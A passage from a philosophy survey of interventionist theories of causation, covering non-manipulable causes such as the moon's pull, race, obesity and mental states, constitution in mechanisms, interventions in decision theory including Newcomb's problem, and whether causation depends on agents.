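But her reason is also a causal claim, and Omar could dispute it. The circularity charge survives in one form, because an experiment tests a causal claim only together with other causal claims that the experimenter takes for granted. If a prediction fails, the result alone does not show which of these claims is false. Non-interventionists face this difficulty too, since someone who accepted Papineau's laws would still have to know whether the heater warmed both rooms. Sofia can therefore fairly reject the second attempt if she had grounds for thinking that the heater warmed both rooms, but not merely because A changed.

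## Can something be a cause if it cannot be changed, or cannot be changed on its own?

Omar could have avoided warming both rooms by using a smaller heater, but in other cases better equipment would not help. Nobody can adjust the moon's gravity. It is unclear what changing a person's race would involve, and it seems impossible to take away someone's thirst without changing their brain. An account that explains causation in terms of interventions has to settle whether any of these can be causes.

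### The moon and the tides

The moon's gravity causes the tides. This claim is easy to interpret using setting interventions, which don't require an explanation of how a variable gets its new value. We can set the moon's pull to what it would be if the moon were 10% farther away, then calculate the tides from Newton's theory. Tidal forces weaken with the cube of distance, so the moon's share of the tides would be about three-quarters as large (1/1.1³ ≈ 0.75).

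If interventions are possibility-constrained, a causal claim can be true only if the relevant intervention is possible in some specified sense. For the claim that the moon's position causes the tides, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be no physically possible process that meets Woodward's conditions M1 to M4. Moving the moon into a new orbit would require another massive body, whose gravity would also affect the tides directly, which violates M2.

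Woodward replied that an intervention need not be physically possible. Newton's theory can be used to work out how the tides would change if only the moon's pull changed, and for Woodward that is enough to make it true that the moon's pull causes the tides. Physicists often reason this way. For example, they calculate how a system would respond to an instantaneous blow, although no real blow is instantaneous, because they have consistent mathematics for it. Woodward requires that the intervention be coherent, meaning that a well-grounded theory can describe it without contradiction and determine what would follow. He admits that this notion of possibility is not perfectly clear.

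One reason to require that interventions be at least possible is that people can run such calculations backwards, as in the earlier example of the universe today and yesterday. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock with this point. Someone could assume a different tide height and calculate a different pull from the moon, but the tides do not cause the moon's pull. Requiring a possible intervention rules out this backwards conclusion, because a barrier across a bay would change the tides there and leave the moon's pull as it was. (The tides do push the moon outward by a few centimetres a year, but that is a separate and much slower effect.) Pearl avoids the problem by writing each equation in causal order from the start, which takes the direction for granted.

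In *Getting Rid of Interventions*, Reutlinger (2012) defended the switch to Lewis's miracles by arguing that Woodward had relaxed the requirement so far that his theory no longer needs interventions. If an intervention need only be logically possible, Reutlinger argued, the theory becomes one more counterfactual theory. If Woodward insists that interventions are indispensable, the theory gives wrong answers about what would happen.

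The philosopher Marcellesi gives an example in which requiring interventions to be only logically possible leads to a wrong answer. Birth control pills do not cause epilepsy, but a world where giving women the pill brings it on is logically possible. If pills cause epilepsy whenever some logically possible intervention on them is followed by epilepsy, then they count as a cause of it. The moon example suggests a way to fix this definition. The intervention itself may break the laws of nature, but what follows must be what would follow under the actual laws. A reviewer of *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepted physically impossible interventions in an account of what causal claims mean, but not in an account of how to infer causes.

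In *Of Miracles and Interventions*, Glynn tried to show that miracles can do everything interventions do, even in cases that defeat Lewis's own theory. Suppose a power cut puts out a hundred lamps and spoils the food in a freezer. On Lewis's ranking, a world where one small miracle prevents the power cut is closer to ours than a world where a hundred miracles keep the lamps lit. So if the lamps had stayed on, the food would have kept, which wrongly makes the lamps going out look like a cause of the spoilage. Interventions give the right answer because an intervention on the lamps must leave the power cut in place, so the food would still spoil. Glynn's remedy was to stipulate a separate miracle for each lamp.

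Miracles can also have side effects. In Woodward's example, a driver in the left lane can't reach an exit on the right and is late for an appointment. If the car miraculously jumped to the right lane, other drivers might swerve or hit it, and the driver would still be late. Woodward's definition excludes these side effects because it requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the choice of lane. Glynn excludes them by holding fixed the fact that certain events, such as a collision, did not happen. His definition requires only that some set of such facts exists, so it doesn't mention causes.

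Imagining the moon changed by a miracle or by an intervention leads to the same conclusion about whether it causes the tides, so the dispute is about circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement on recent criticisms discusses another kind of cause that cannot be manipulated, for which the conclusions differ because it is unclear what change to imagine.

### Species, race and sex

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin had a motto, "no causation without manipulation", which Holland reported in 1986. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, explains that Holland did not require anyone to carry out the manipulation, since physical or ethical obstacles might prevent it. But an analyst must be able to name an intervention that someone could hypothetically make, and Holland thought there was none for a person's sex. He thought that saying a student did well in an exam because she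 is a woman means only that women did better than men, while saying she did well because her teacher coached her is a causal claim.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's sympathetic reconstruction, changing a variable means that the same thing goes from one value to another. For example, a particle can move and still be the same particle. But if the variable is "animal", with the values lizard, kitten and raven, nobody has a coherent idea of changing a raven into a kitten. So on this view, being a raven does not cause a bird to be black.

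Setting interventions reveal no problem with treating the kind of animal as a cause, since one can write an equation in which "kitten" yields warm blood and "lizard" yields cold blood, and then switch the value. People who find it obvious that being a raven makes a bird black will count this in favour of setting interventions. Others will want to replace the claim about ravens with one about the genes and biochemical pathways that colour their feathers. The replacement seems better, since a biologist could use it to change the colour.

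The same policy is less attractive when applied to people. De Vreese (2009) quotes Clark Glymour's objection that, on Woodward's account, a woman's sex or race cannot be a cause of how somebody else treats her. An account of causation would be seriously flawed if it implied that racial discrimination is impossible.

Experiments on discrimination suggest an answer. Researchers send employers equivalent job applications and choose at random which ones carry a name that is common among black people. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger points out that such experiments manipulate a signal of race, not race itself. Changing a name on a form is a clearly defined intervention, and it does not require anyone to imagine the applicant being born to different parents. These experiments bear directly on the American appeals court's question of whether an employer would have treated someone of a different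 race in the same way.

Such experiments have limits. A name may also suggest a social class, so changing it could affect the employer's response through class rather than race. The experiments also wouldn't detect effects that don't depend on what the employer perceives. If a city once refused to let black families buy houses near good schools, their grandchildren may have weaker applications, and changing the names would not show why. To study that, researchers would need to ask what would have happened under a different housing policy, which is also something people can change.

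### Obesity

People can change how fat they are in many ways. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticized observational studies that had found a strong effect of obesity on mortality. Their paper focused on body mass index (BMI), weight divided by the square of height. Someone might reach a BMI of 20 by exercise, diet or liposuction, and might live longer after one than after another. Because the studies did not specify which of these they were comparing, Hernán and Taubman concluded that the studies' causal question had no definite meaning. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary that defends this view, adds that losing weight from the waist may have different consequences from losing it from the hips.

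Vandenbroucke and colleagues objected that the same reasoning would disqualify high blood pressure and inherited cancer genes, and that epidemiologists would then study only interventions, not the causes of disease. Defenders replied that an intervention must be well defined, but nobody has to be able to carry it out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) asked in their *Authors' Reply* what makes an intervention well defined. The question is fair because any description leaves something open. "Exercise for an hour a day" covers both swimming and weightlifting, which may affect mortality differently.

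Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejected the demand to specify how obesity would be changed. He takes do(obesity = x) to mean an ideal change in the amount of fat, with the rest of the body free to respond as usual. Diet and exercise have side effects, but those are not effects of obesity. Pearl compares obesity to the pressure of a gas, which people can change only by changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas. Tyre pressure still has a definite effect on how bumpy a ride is.

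Knowing the effect of a variable that nobody can set directly is useful even to people who can use only real interventions. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives a linear model in which an intervention affects an outcome only through such a variable. Suppose a diet reduces body fat by *a* kilograms, and each kilogram less adds *b* months of life. If the diet works only by reducing fat, it adds *ab* months. If *b* is zero, the diet does not lengthen life, and neither will any future drug that works only by reducing fat. If people on the diet gain more than *ab* months, the excess comes from something else the diet does.

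Researchers can also test the value of *b* indirectly. They can calculate from their model how much a diet should lengthen life, then assign the diet at random and see whether it lengthens life by that much. If the prediction fails, something in the model is wrong.

Pearl's argument works well for pressure because a balloon's skin responds the same way to the pressure inside it whether heat or extra gas produced that pressure. It is less clear that BMI has an effect of its own, regardless of what produced it. Pearl accepts that BMI is only a rough measure and that obesity should ideally be represented by a list of factors. But in accepting this he concedes a good deal to Hernán and Taubman, because the studies they criticized compared people by BMI, and people with the same BMI can differ in those factors.

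### Total cholesterol

A case from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines shows what can go wrong when one number stands for several factors. Total cholesterol is, leaving out some smaller components, the sum of the cholesterol carried by two kinds of particle, LDL and HDL. High levels of LDL promote the fatty deposits in arteries that lead to heart attacks, while HDL can remove cholesterol from them. To put invented numbers on the case, suppose that each extra unit of LDL raises the risk of heart disease by 0.2 percentage points and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 0.3 points. Raising total cholesterol by 20 units could then have any of these effects:

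| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | +20 | +4 points |
| +15 | +5 | +20 | +1.5 points |
| +12 | +8 | +20 | 0 |
| 0 | +20 | +20 | −6 points |

So raising total cholesterol by 20 units has no single effect on risk. A survey would still produce a single figure. If people whose total is 20 units higher typically have 15 more units of LDL and 5 more of HDL, their risk will be 1.5 points higher, even if there are no confounders. That figure reflects the population's usual mixture of LDL and HDL. A company that relied on it might develop a drug that lowers total cholesterol by 20 units entirely by lowering HDL, which would raise risk by 6 points.

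The do-operator does not remove the ambiguity. If a model contains only total cholesterol and heart disease, do(total = 200) gives a result that reflects the usual mixture of LDL and HDL. If the model also contains LDL and HDL, the operation replaces the equation total = LDL + HDL with total = 200 and leaves LDL and HDL as they were. Heart disease then doesn't change, but the variable set to 200 is no longer total cholesterol, because it no longer has to equal the sum of LDL and HDL. The sensible course is to intervene on LDL and HDL separately, in keeping with Pearl's suggestion that obesity should be a list of factors.

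### Thirst and the brain state beneath it

Total cholesterol cannot change unless LDL or HDL changes too. This is an example of supervenience, in which one set of facts cannot differ without some difference in a more basic set. Many philosophers think that mental states supervene on brain states, so that two people with exactly the same brain states would feel and want the same things.

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that, if this is so, Woodward's original definitions prevent mental states from causing anything. Suppose Ann is thirsty and walks to the kitchen for a drink. The argument has five steps:

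1. Anything that changes whether Ann is thirsty also changes her brain state, because her thirst supervenes on it.
2. Her brain state is a cause of her walking to the kitchen.
3. Her brain state does not lie on a causal route from her thirst to her walking. It underlies the thirst at the same moment, and the thirst does not cause it.
4. M4 requires an intervention to leave the other causes of her walking as they were, unless they lie on that route. So nothing that changes her thirst is an intervention on it with respect to her walking.
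5. X causes Y only if some intervention on X would change Y. So Ann's thirst does not cause her to walk to the kitchen.

Woodward's answer about the moon does not help here. It is coherent to suppose that the moon's pull changes while nothing else affecting the tides changes, but if thirst supervenes on the brain, it is incoherent to suppose that Ann's thirst changes while her brain stays exactly the same.

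Someone who thinks that thirst is identical to a brain state can avoid the argument, because changing one is then the same as changing the other. Baumgartner's target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states but are not identical to them. Several defenders of that view had hoped interventionism would show how the mind can make a difference to the body.

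The argument also applies far beyond the mind. Air pressure supervenes on the motion of air molecules, which push on the barometer. If air pressure is not identical to any particular arrangement of molecules, the same five steps lead to the conclusion that it does not cause the barometer's reading. Few people would accept this, which suggests that the definition is at fault.

Woodward therefore amended his account so that an intervention on X may also change whatever X supervenes on, and a test of whether X causes Y need not hold those things fixed. Any other causes of Y must still be held fixed. This fits how experimenters work. Psychologists who make people thirsty with salty crisps might check that the crisps do not also make them tired, but they would not try to hold fixed the brain states that underlie thirst, since nobody could then become thirsty.

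Baumgartner objected that the amendment makes mental causation possible but leaves no way to find evidence for it. Every experiment that changes Ann's thirst also changes her brain state, so the hypothesis that both cause her to walk predicts the same results as the hypothesis that only her brain state does. An interventionist can reply that there is nothing further to find out, because calling thirst a cause only means that changing it, along with whatever underlies it, would change what Ann does. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't tell us whether the mind contributes something that the brain does not.

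The amended definition may also count too many things as causes. Suppose a painter ruins a beautiful picture by covering it with heavy paint, and the nail it hangs on gives way. The picture's beauty supervenes on the paint, so the amendment allows an intervention on the beauty to change the paint too. Covering the picture then counts as an intervention on its beauty that makes the picture fall, so the loss of beauty would be a cause of the fall.

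One repair is to require that changing a cause have the same effect however the change is made. Scraping off the paint would also ruin the picture, but would make it lighter, so its beauty would no longer count as a cause of its weight. Total cholesterol fails this test too. Air pressure passes, because the needle moves the same way whichever arrangement of molecules produces the pressure. Woodward has favoured such a requirement for mental causes. Thirst would meet it if all the brain states that amount to being thirsty made Ann go for a drink, and neuroscientists could investigate whether they do.

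Relations other than supervenience can also prevent people from changing two things separately. Friend (2021), in *Intervening on time derivatives*, considers a speed gun, whose reading depends on a car's velocity but not on how far away the car is. For velocity to count as a direct cause of the reading, Woodward's original definition requires one intervention to change the velocity while an independent one holds the position fixed. But changing the car's velocity also changes its later position. In five seconds, a car travels 100 metres at 20 metres per second and 150 metres at 30.

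Friend considers allowing the change in position, much as Woodward allows changes in the brain, but finds that Woodward's available responses either fail to count velocity as a cause or wrongly count position as one. Friend's solution is to coordinate interventions and let them affect more than their targets. If the faster car starts 50 metres farther back, both cars are in the same place after five seconds, but the speed gun gives different readings. The original definition excludes this comparison because the starting point depends on the chosen speed, even though a sensible experimenter would make it.

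### Parts and wholes

Neuroscientists often explain an animal's behavior by describing the parts of its brain that produce it, which raises the question of which parts belong to the mechanism. A mouse needs both its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and a heartbeat to find its way through a maze, but a good explanation would treat the two differently. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if intervening on the part changes the activity and intervening on the activity changes the part. For example, researchers might damage the hippocampus and see whether the mouse gets lost, then have a mouse navigate a maze and see whether its hippocampus becomes more active.

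Craver wanted constitution, the relation between a part and the whole, to differ from causation. Causes are separate from their effects, and usually the effect depends on the cause but not the reverse. But a part lies inside the whole, and in Craver's account each depends on the other. Intervening on both the part and the whole would also help to exclude parts that merely change when an animal navigates, such as tissue that warms up but can be cooled without affecting navigation.

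The test runs into the same difficulty as mental causation. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain that Craver required ideal interventions in Woodward's sense. The mouse's navigating supervenes on what its parts are doing, so nothing can change the navigating without changing some of the parts. If the whole is neither identical to its parts nor a cause of them, this change reaches the parts by a route that bypasses the whole, which makes an ideal intervention on the whole impossible. No part can then pass both halves of the test, so either no part belongs to the mechanism, if passing both is necessary for belonging, or the test never shows that a part belongs, if passing both is only sufficient.

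*Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) proposes a way to explain the experiments without supposing that wholes act on their own parts. It treats interventions on the whole as "fat-handed", meaning they change more than one thing at once. Putting the mouse in a maze changes both its behaviour and its hippocampus, just as Omar's heater warmed both rooms. Neither change causes the other. This account describes the experiments well, but it gives up the idea that they contain an ideal intervention on the whole.

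In 2021 Craver and colleagues replaced mutual manipulability with an account on which a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the input that starts an activity and the output that completes it. When the mouse navigates the maze, the input might be the sight of the maze and the output the mouse's arrival at the food. Researchers can show the mouse the maze and record activity in its hippocampus, or disrupt the hippocampus and see whether the mouse still reaches the food. Neither experiment requires intervening on navigation as a whole, so the argument from supervenience no longer applies.

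Baumgartner and Casini think the new account gives up too much. They object that it makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, although Craver had set out to show that the two were different. They also object that the new experiments can only show that a part belongs, so they provide no grounds for excluding any part, such as the heart. And they find the phrase "causally between" unclear. They defend a different theory of constitution, on which, roughly, a whole and the parts that constitute it are coupled so closely that no intervention could separate them.

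*Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) agrees that the new account turns constitution into causation, but draws the opposite conclusion. The paper's examples are experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. Researchers can stimulate a cell and measure the sodium ions that flow in through channels in its membrane, or block the channels and find that no pulse follows. These experiments show that the flow of sodium is a step between the stimulus and the pulse. According to the paper, the experiments show no further relation between part and whole, and mechanistic explanations do not need one.

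This seems true of the experiments. Each one changes a stimulus or a channel, and its result is something that happens afterwards. Biologists learned that the channels are parts of the cell by locating them. Blocking the channels shows only that the pulse depends on them.

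## Should someone making a choice treat it as an intervention?

Most people want to know about causes so that they can decide what to do. Someone thinking of taking up smoking wants to know how likely they would be to get lung cancer if they smoked. One answer is P(cancer | smokes), the rate of lung cancer among people who smoke. Another is P(cancer | do(smokes)), the rate if an outside intervention made people smoke. Only the second bears on whether avoiding smoking is what Cartwright called an effective strategy for avoiding lung cancer.

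In 1959, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a gene might both incline people to smoke and cause lung cancer, while smoking itself did not cause the disease (Stern 2016, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*). If this were true, the two rates would be far apart. The hypothesis is false, but philosophers still use it as a test case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population has the gene, that 90% of carriers and 10% of other people smoke, and that 20% of carriers and nobody else get lung cancer. Then 90% of smokers carry the gene, so 18% of smokers get cancer, compared with 2% of non-smokers. If an intervention made everyone smoke, or stopped everyone from smoking, 10% would get cancer either way.

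Suppose also that the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 point to somebody and that cancer would cost them 100. The expected value of each act depends on which rates they use:

| | Smoking | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Rates among people who act that way | 1 − 18 = −17 | −2 |
| Rates after an intervention | 1 − 10 = −9 | −10 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. In its simplest form, it uses the first row and so recommends not smoking. Causal decision theorists use the second row, because giving up smoking would deprive this person of a pleasure without changing their genes.

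Most philosophers had treated this as a dispute about what makes a choice rational. Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that both sides could accept the same rule, to choose the act with the highest expected value given that it occurs. The two sides disagree about whether the act is an intervention. If smoking is an ordinary event with its usual causes, it is evidence of the gene. If the decision to smoke is an intervention, it comes from outside the causal graph and, by the causal Markov condition, is independent of the gene. The chance of cancer is then 10% for either act, as the deletion rule also implies. Pearl went further and proposed that people should use P(outcome | do(act)) for every decision.

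### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to a harder case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the player chooses, a predictor has put the million in the opaque box if they expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the players who take one box and 99% of those who take both.

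If the player treats the choice as an ordinary event, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000.

The choice can't affect a prediction already made. The two are correlated because something about the player, such as their habits of thought, influenced both. An intervention would cut the choice off from those habits, so the probability p that the million is in the box would be the same for either choice. Taking one box would then be worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both would be worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

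Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so usually leave much richer. The standard reply is that the predictor rewards irrational people. Meek and Glymour's proposal suggests a different reply, that the 99% figure applies to players whose choices had the usual causes, and a player who intervened would be an exception. But few players have any reason to think they are exceptions.

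Stern considers a player who is unsure whether the choice is an intervention and averages the two calculations, weighting each by how likely they think it is to apply. With these numbers, taking both boxes rather than one gains $1,000 if the choice is an intervention and loses $979,000 if it is not. The player should therefore take both only if they are more than 979/980 sure, or about 99.9%, that the choice is an intervention.

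### Choices with causes

Ordinary choices also have causes, and Papineau argues that they are not generally interventions. In one of Papineau's examples, wealthy parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and their children would do better in exams at any school. Suppose that half of all families are wealthy, and that 80% of wealthy families but only 20% of the others choose an expensive school. The average exam scores might be these:

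| | Expensive school | Cheap school |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy families | 75 | 70 |
| Other families | 55 | 50 |
| All families | 71 | 54 |

The parents choose freely in the everyday sense, but their choices break Woodward's condition M3, because wealth influences both the choice and the result. A parent who relied on the bottom row would expect an expensive school to add 17 points, when it adds only 5. Papineau points out that if choices were generally interventions, nobody would need to worry about such misleading correlations. Researchers could just record what people chose and what happened next.

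The right figure for the parent is still 5 points, the same difference an intervention would make. So a chooser can use P(outcome | do(act)) without believing that the choice is an intervention. In Papineau's terms, the 5 points are the average effect of choosing an expensive school, which the adjustment formula also gives.

Papineau also shows that, if the causes are deterministic, the average effect of an act is the probability that it will be decisive. Suppose a child passes an exam if they go to an expensive school and have a certain talent, or if they have a good tutor. Let 30% of children have the talent and 50% have the tutor, independently of each other and of the school. Then 65% pass at expensive schools and 50% at cheap ones. The 15-point difference is the probability that a child has the talent but no tutor, and so will pass only at an expensive school.

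Some choices could not be interventions. Stern argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem could not be wrong, nothing outside the causal graph could influence the choice, because such an influence would sometimes make the choice differ from the prediction. Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, describes a less extreme case, in which a player's character fully determines the choice and the predictor makes mistakes only because they cannot read the character perfectly. This player can't intervene either, but still has a decision to make. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, although almost nobody thinks their choices are free from prior causes.

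Conversely, a random electrical fluctuation in a player's muscles might move their hand towards one box. This could meet the technical definition of an intervention, yet the player would have no control over it.

### Knowing what influences the choice

Parents usually know whether they are wealthy. Among wealthy families, children at expensive schools score 5 points higher, so a wealthy parent who takes their wealth into account will expect a 5-point difference whether they use ordinary or interventional probabilities.

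The same may be true of the smoking gene. If it makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, then someone who notices the craving learns nothing more from their choice about whether they have the gene. Among people with equally strong cravings, smokers are no more likely than non-smokers to carry it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, names Ellery Eells and Price as prominent defenders of this kind of argument. The defence allows evidential decision theorists to agree that smoking would be rational if Fisher's hypothesis were true.

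The defence works only if people know what is influencing them, and it can fail even then. Stern describes a predictor who foresees both what a player feels inclined to do and whether the player will act on that inclination. Players who feel inclined to take one box still learn something about the prediction when they take it.

### Treating the choice as open

Another reply is that people should treat a choice as open while they are making it, even if an observer could trace its causes. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that our present volitions are, for us, "irrelevant to any past event", although other people might treat them as signs of the past. Menzies and Price tentatively counted Ramsey among their predecessors. Their agent probabilities express a similar idea, because they are assigned as if the act had no earlier history.

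Christopher Hitchcock applied the idea to people who know something about the future. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* illustrates this with a smoker in a world where smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. An infallible oracle tells the smoker that their lungs will blacken. On Hitchcock's approach, the smoker first treats smoking as an intervention and then takes the oracle's news into account. Smoking then gives no further evidence of cancer, so a smoker who enjoys it may as well smoke.

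Some causal decision theorists say that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, so a chooser can ignore the possibility that it isn't one. J. L. Mackie similarly thought that if a player's character determined the choice, and the predictor had assessed that character perfectly, the player had no need to make up their mind. Michael Dummett replied that this player might despair at the thought that the predictor already knows, but would still have to decide. Dummett seems right, because a player who does not yet know what they will do, and who will do whatever they decide, has a decision to make.

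Treating a choice as open can also mean ignoring what the choice reveals about the person making it. In an example from Andy Egan, somebody can press a button that will kill all psychopaths, and believes that only a psychopath would press it. They would like to be rid of psychopaths but do not want to die. If they treat pressing the button as an intervention, pressing it is no evidence that they are a psychopath, so they should press it as long as they think they probably aren't one. According to Stern, most philosophers think they should not press it.

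Stern's solution was to add the chooser's intention to the causal graph and ask what might have influenced it. For example, Moriah wants to make her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but Moriah knows that it has no influence on her intention, so she has no reason to expect fatigue. But an obsession with Halloween might have influenced her intention, and children with that obsession tend to be ostracized at school. Her intention is therefore some evidence that she will be ostracized, even though colouring her skin would not cause it.

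On this approach, people who suspect that Fisher's gene has influenced their intention to smoke have some reason not to smoke. Stern accepts this, although most philosophers disagree. The intention would be evidence of the gene, but abstaining would not remove it. Papineau considers this decisive, because a rational choice has to make the desired result more likely, not just indicate that it is likely.

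### Interventions that are still evidence

Even a genuine intervention can be evidence about something it does not affect. In an example Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. An infallible crystal ball shows a resident that their own door will be down tomorrow. If the resident leaves the door alone, the burglar has probably picked their house, but if the resident kicks it down first, the chance of a burglary is only 1 in 1,000.

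The kick has no influence on which house the burglar picks. But the door's fall is a collider, a common effect of the kick and the burglar, and knowing from the crystal ball that it will happen makes the two correlated. Under Meek and Glymour's rule, a resident who feared burglary enough should therefore kick down the door. Stern proposes that the resident instead reason as if a further intervention will bring the door down, independently of both the kick and the burglar. This removes the correlation, but the resident has no evidence that the door will fall in that way. Stern defends the assumption as a condition for treating the choice as genuine, not as something the resident ought to believe.

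A similar problem arises without crystal balls when people are unsure of the probabilities. Stern raised a version of it, and Schwarz gives numbers for it. Suppose somebody gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, there is a 90% chance that they will intervene to smoke and a 90% chance that they will get cancer. On the second, both chances are 10%. On each hypothesis, the intervention and cancer are independent. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, whose probability rises from 50% to 90%. The probability of cancer therefore rises from 50% to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%.

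Schwarz favours a solution from Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The chooser works out the expected value of each act under each hypothesis, then averages the results using the credences they had before acting. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the opaque box is full and the other is that it is empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more under each hypothesis, so a chooser using this method takes both, whether or not the choice is an intervention. Schwarz concludes that decision theory does not need interventions. It still needs causal knowledge, because the chooser has to know that the choice cannot change what is in the box.

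Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, tries to preserve the treatment of choices as interventions by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. One restriction is that choosers must be certain of the chance that they will choose each option. Schwarz's smoker is not certain, because the two hypotheses assign different chances to smoking. A stronger restriction would require every option to have the same chance. This would also help to justify Stern's treatment of the fallen door, but it would imply that carriers of Fisher's gene, 90% of whom smoke in the example above, do not genuinely choose to smoke. Stern acknowledges that such restrictions may be too demanding.

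### Does causation explain rational action?

Papineau explains rational action in terms of causation. On his view, people have reason to do something for the sake of a result to the extent that doing it would make the result more likely by causing it. Agency theorists such as Menzies and Price instead explain causation in terms of rational action. They can then say why causes matter to people making decisions, which is harder to explain if the concept of causation has nothing to do with deciding.

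Papineau also finds, in occasional remarks by Pearl and Woodward, the idea that actions are correlated with their results in a special way, and that causation consists in such correlation. He replies that there is no such special correlation. If Fisher had been right, smoking would still have been a good predictor of cancer. The correlation would have been a poor guide to whether to smoke, but only because smoking would not have caused cancer.

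The school example is a good objection to equating causation with the correlation between what people do and what happens to them. It is a weaker objection to Menzies and Price's account, because their agent probabilities leave out the history of the parents' choices. But explaining why the parents should leave out that history raises the circularity problem again.

People can learn a lot about interventions by acting, even if actions and interventions differ. Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, calls human actions an important class of interventions, because a deliberate act often breaks the connection between a variable and its earlier causes. In Ismael's example, breath that smells of cigarettes is correlated with cancer, but giving people mints would not lower the cancer rate. How much people can learn from an action depends on why they perform it. If smokers buy more mints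 than other people do, a survey might find a correlation between mints and cancer, which would disappear if the mints were handed out at random.

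## Would there be causes if there were no agents?

In his 1912 essay "On the Notion of Cause", Bertrand Russell argued that advanced physics has no use for causes. One of his reasons was that most basic physical laws work equally well in both directions of time. When two billiard balls collide without losing energy, a physicist can use Newton's laws to calculate their later motion from their earlier motion, or the reverse. But causation seems to run only one way, since striking a ball changes where it goes but not where it came from.

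Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age", but later, in 1927, he wrote that "all science rests upon induction and causality" (quoted in Frisch 2020, *Notes to Causation in Physics*). Why causation has a direction in time remained a puzzle. According to Frisch's *Causation in Physics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on some particles show that not every basic law is the same in both directions of time. But these exceptions are too slight to explain why nobody can change the past.

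### Agents who live backwards

Price thinks the direction of causation reflects the standpoint of beings who make choices. Anyone making a choice treats some matters as fixed and others as open. They have to treat whatever they could know before choosing as fixed, because nobody can know a fact in advance and still have the power to decide it. People can know a good deal about the past before they choose, so they hold it fixed and look for ways to affect what comes later.

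Price then imagines agents for whom this is reversed. In our part of the universe, entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder, rises over time, as when milk spreads through coffee. Suppose that in some distant region it rises in the opposite direction. Agents there would remember what we call the future and act on what we call the past. They would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects, and Price holds that neither side would be wrong. He compares causes to foreigners. People on each side of a border correctly call those on the other side foreigners. Foreigners are real, but who is a foreigner depends on who is speaking.

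This view allows that there were causes before there were agents. We can say that sunsets were red before any animal could see them, because we apply our own colour words when we describe the distant past. Price thinks we apply our own causal standards in the same way to times and places without agents.

Woodward agrees that people developed the idea of causation because they can manipulate things. But he argues that they discovered a relationship that would hold even if they could not manipulate anything, or did not exist. If the relationship depended on human abilities or interests, he says, people would need "god-like powers" to bring it into being. His conditions for an intervention do not mention agents, so they can be met in a world without agents. Woodward also asks why evolution would have led animals to distinguish causes from correlations if there were only correlations in the world.

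Price replies that a distinction can be useful without being part of an impartial description of the world. A map of a forest doesn't need a "you are here" mark, but a lost walker has to know where "here" is to use the map. He also challenges Woodward to explain how anyone could know the direction of causation in remote places. Suppose two tunnels through spacetime lead to the same distant region, and clocks sent through one arrive running in the opposite direction of time to clocks sent through the other. Which events visitors could bring about, and by what means, would depend on the tunnel they had used. Woodward must then either rely on the visitors' standpoint, as Price does, or insist that there is a fact about the direction of causation that nobody could discover.

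Woodward's definition is not enough to answer this objection, because it takes the direction of causation for granted. If that direction depended on one's standpoint, whether a change counts as an intervention would also depend on it.

A physical fact might settle the direction instead. "Down" doesn't depend on who is pointing, even though people in Spain and New Zealand point in opposite directions. It means towards the centre of the planet, so astronomers can work out which way is down on a planet that nobody has visited. If causes similarly lie towards the low-entropy end of a process, the distant region has its own direction of causation, whichever tunnel visitors take. Price could still say that only agents have a reason to care about this direction, but that is a much weaker claim than that the direction depends on them.

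### Limited agents in a physical world

In *Causation in a Physical World*, Ismael explains the direction of causation using the philosopher David Albert's account of entropy. Albert assumes that the laws of motion work in both directions of time, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (the Past Hypothesis), and that a rule gives the probability of each exact arrangement of particles compatible with how things look on a large scale. Some of these arrangements would lead to falling entropy, but the rule makes them extremely improbable. Entropy therefore almost certainly rises, even though the laws of motion favour neither direction.

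Ismael then considers a small intervention, such as moving a cup to the edge of a table, while holding fixed everything else that people have recorded or could have recorded about the present, including the contents of libraries and databases. Moving the cup changes the probability of later events, such as a spill, but makes no difference to the large-scale past. If the basic laws are reversible, a different present implies some difference in the past, but that difference is only in the arrangement of particles, and nobody could have noticed or used it.

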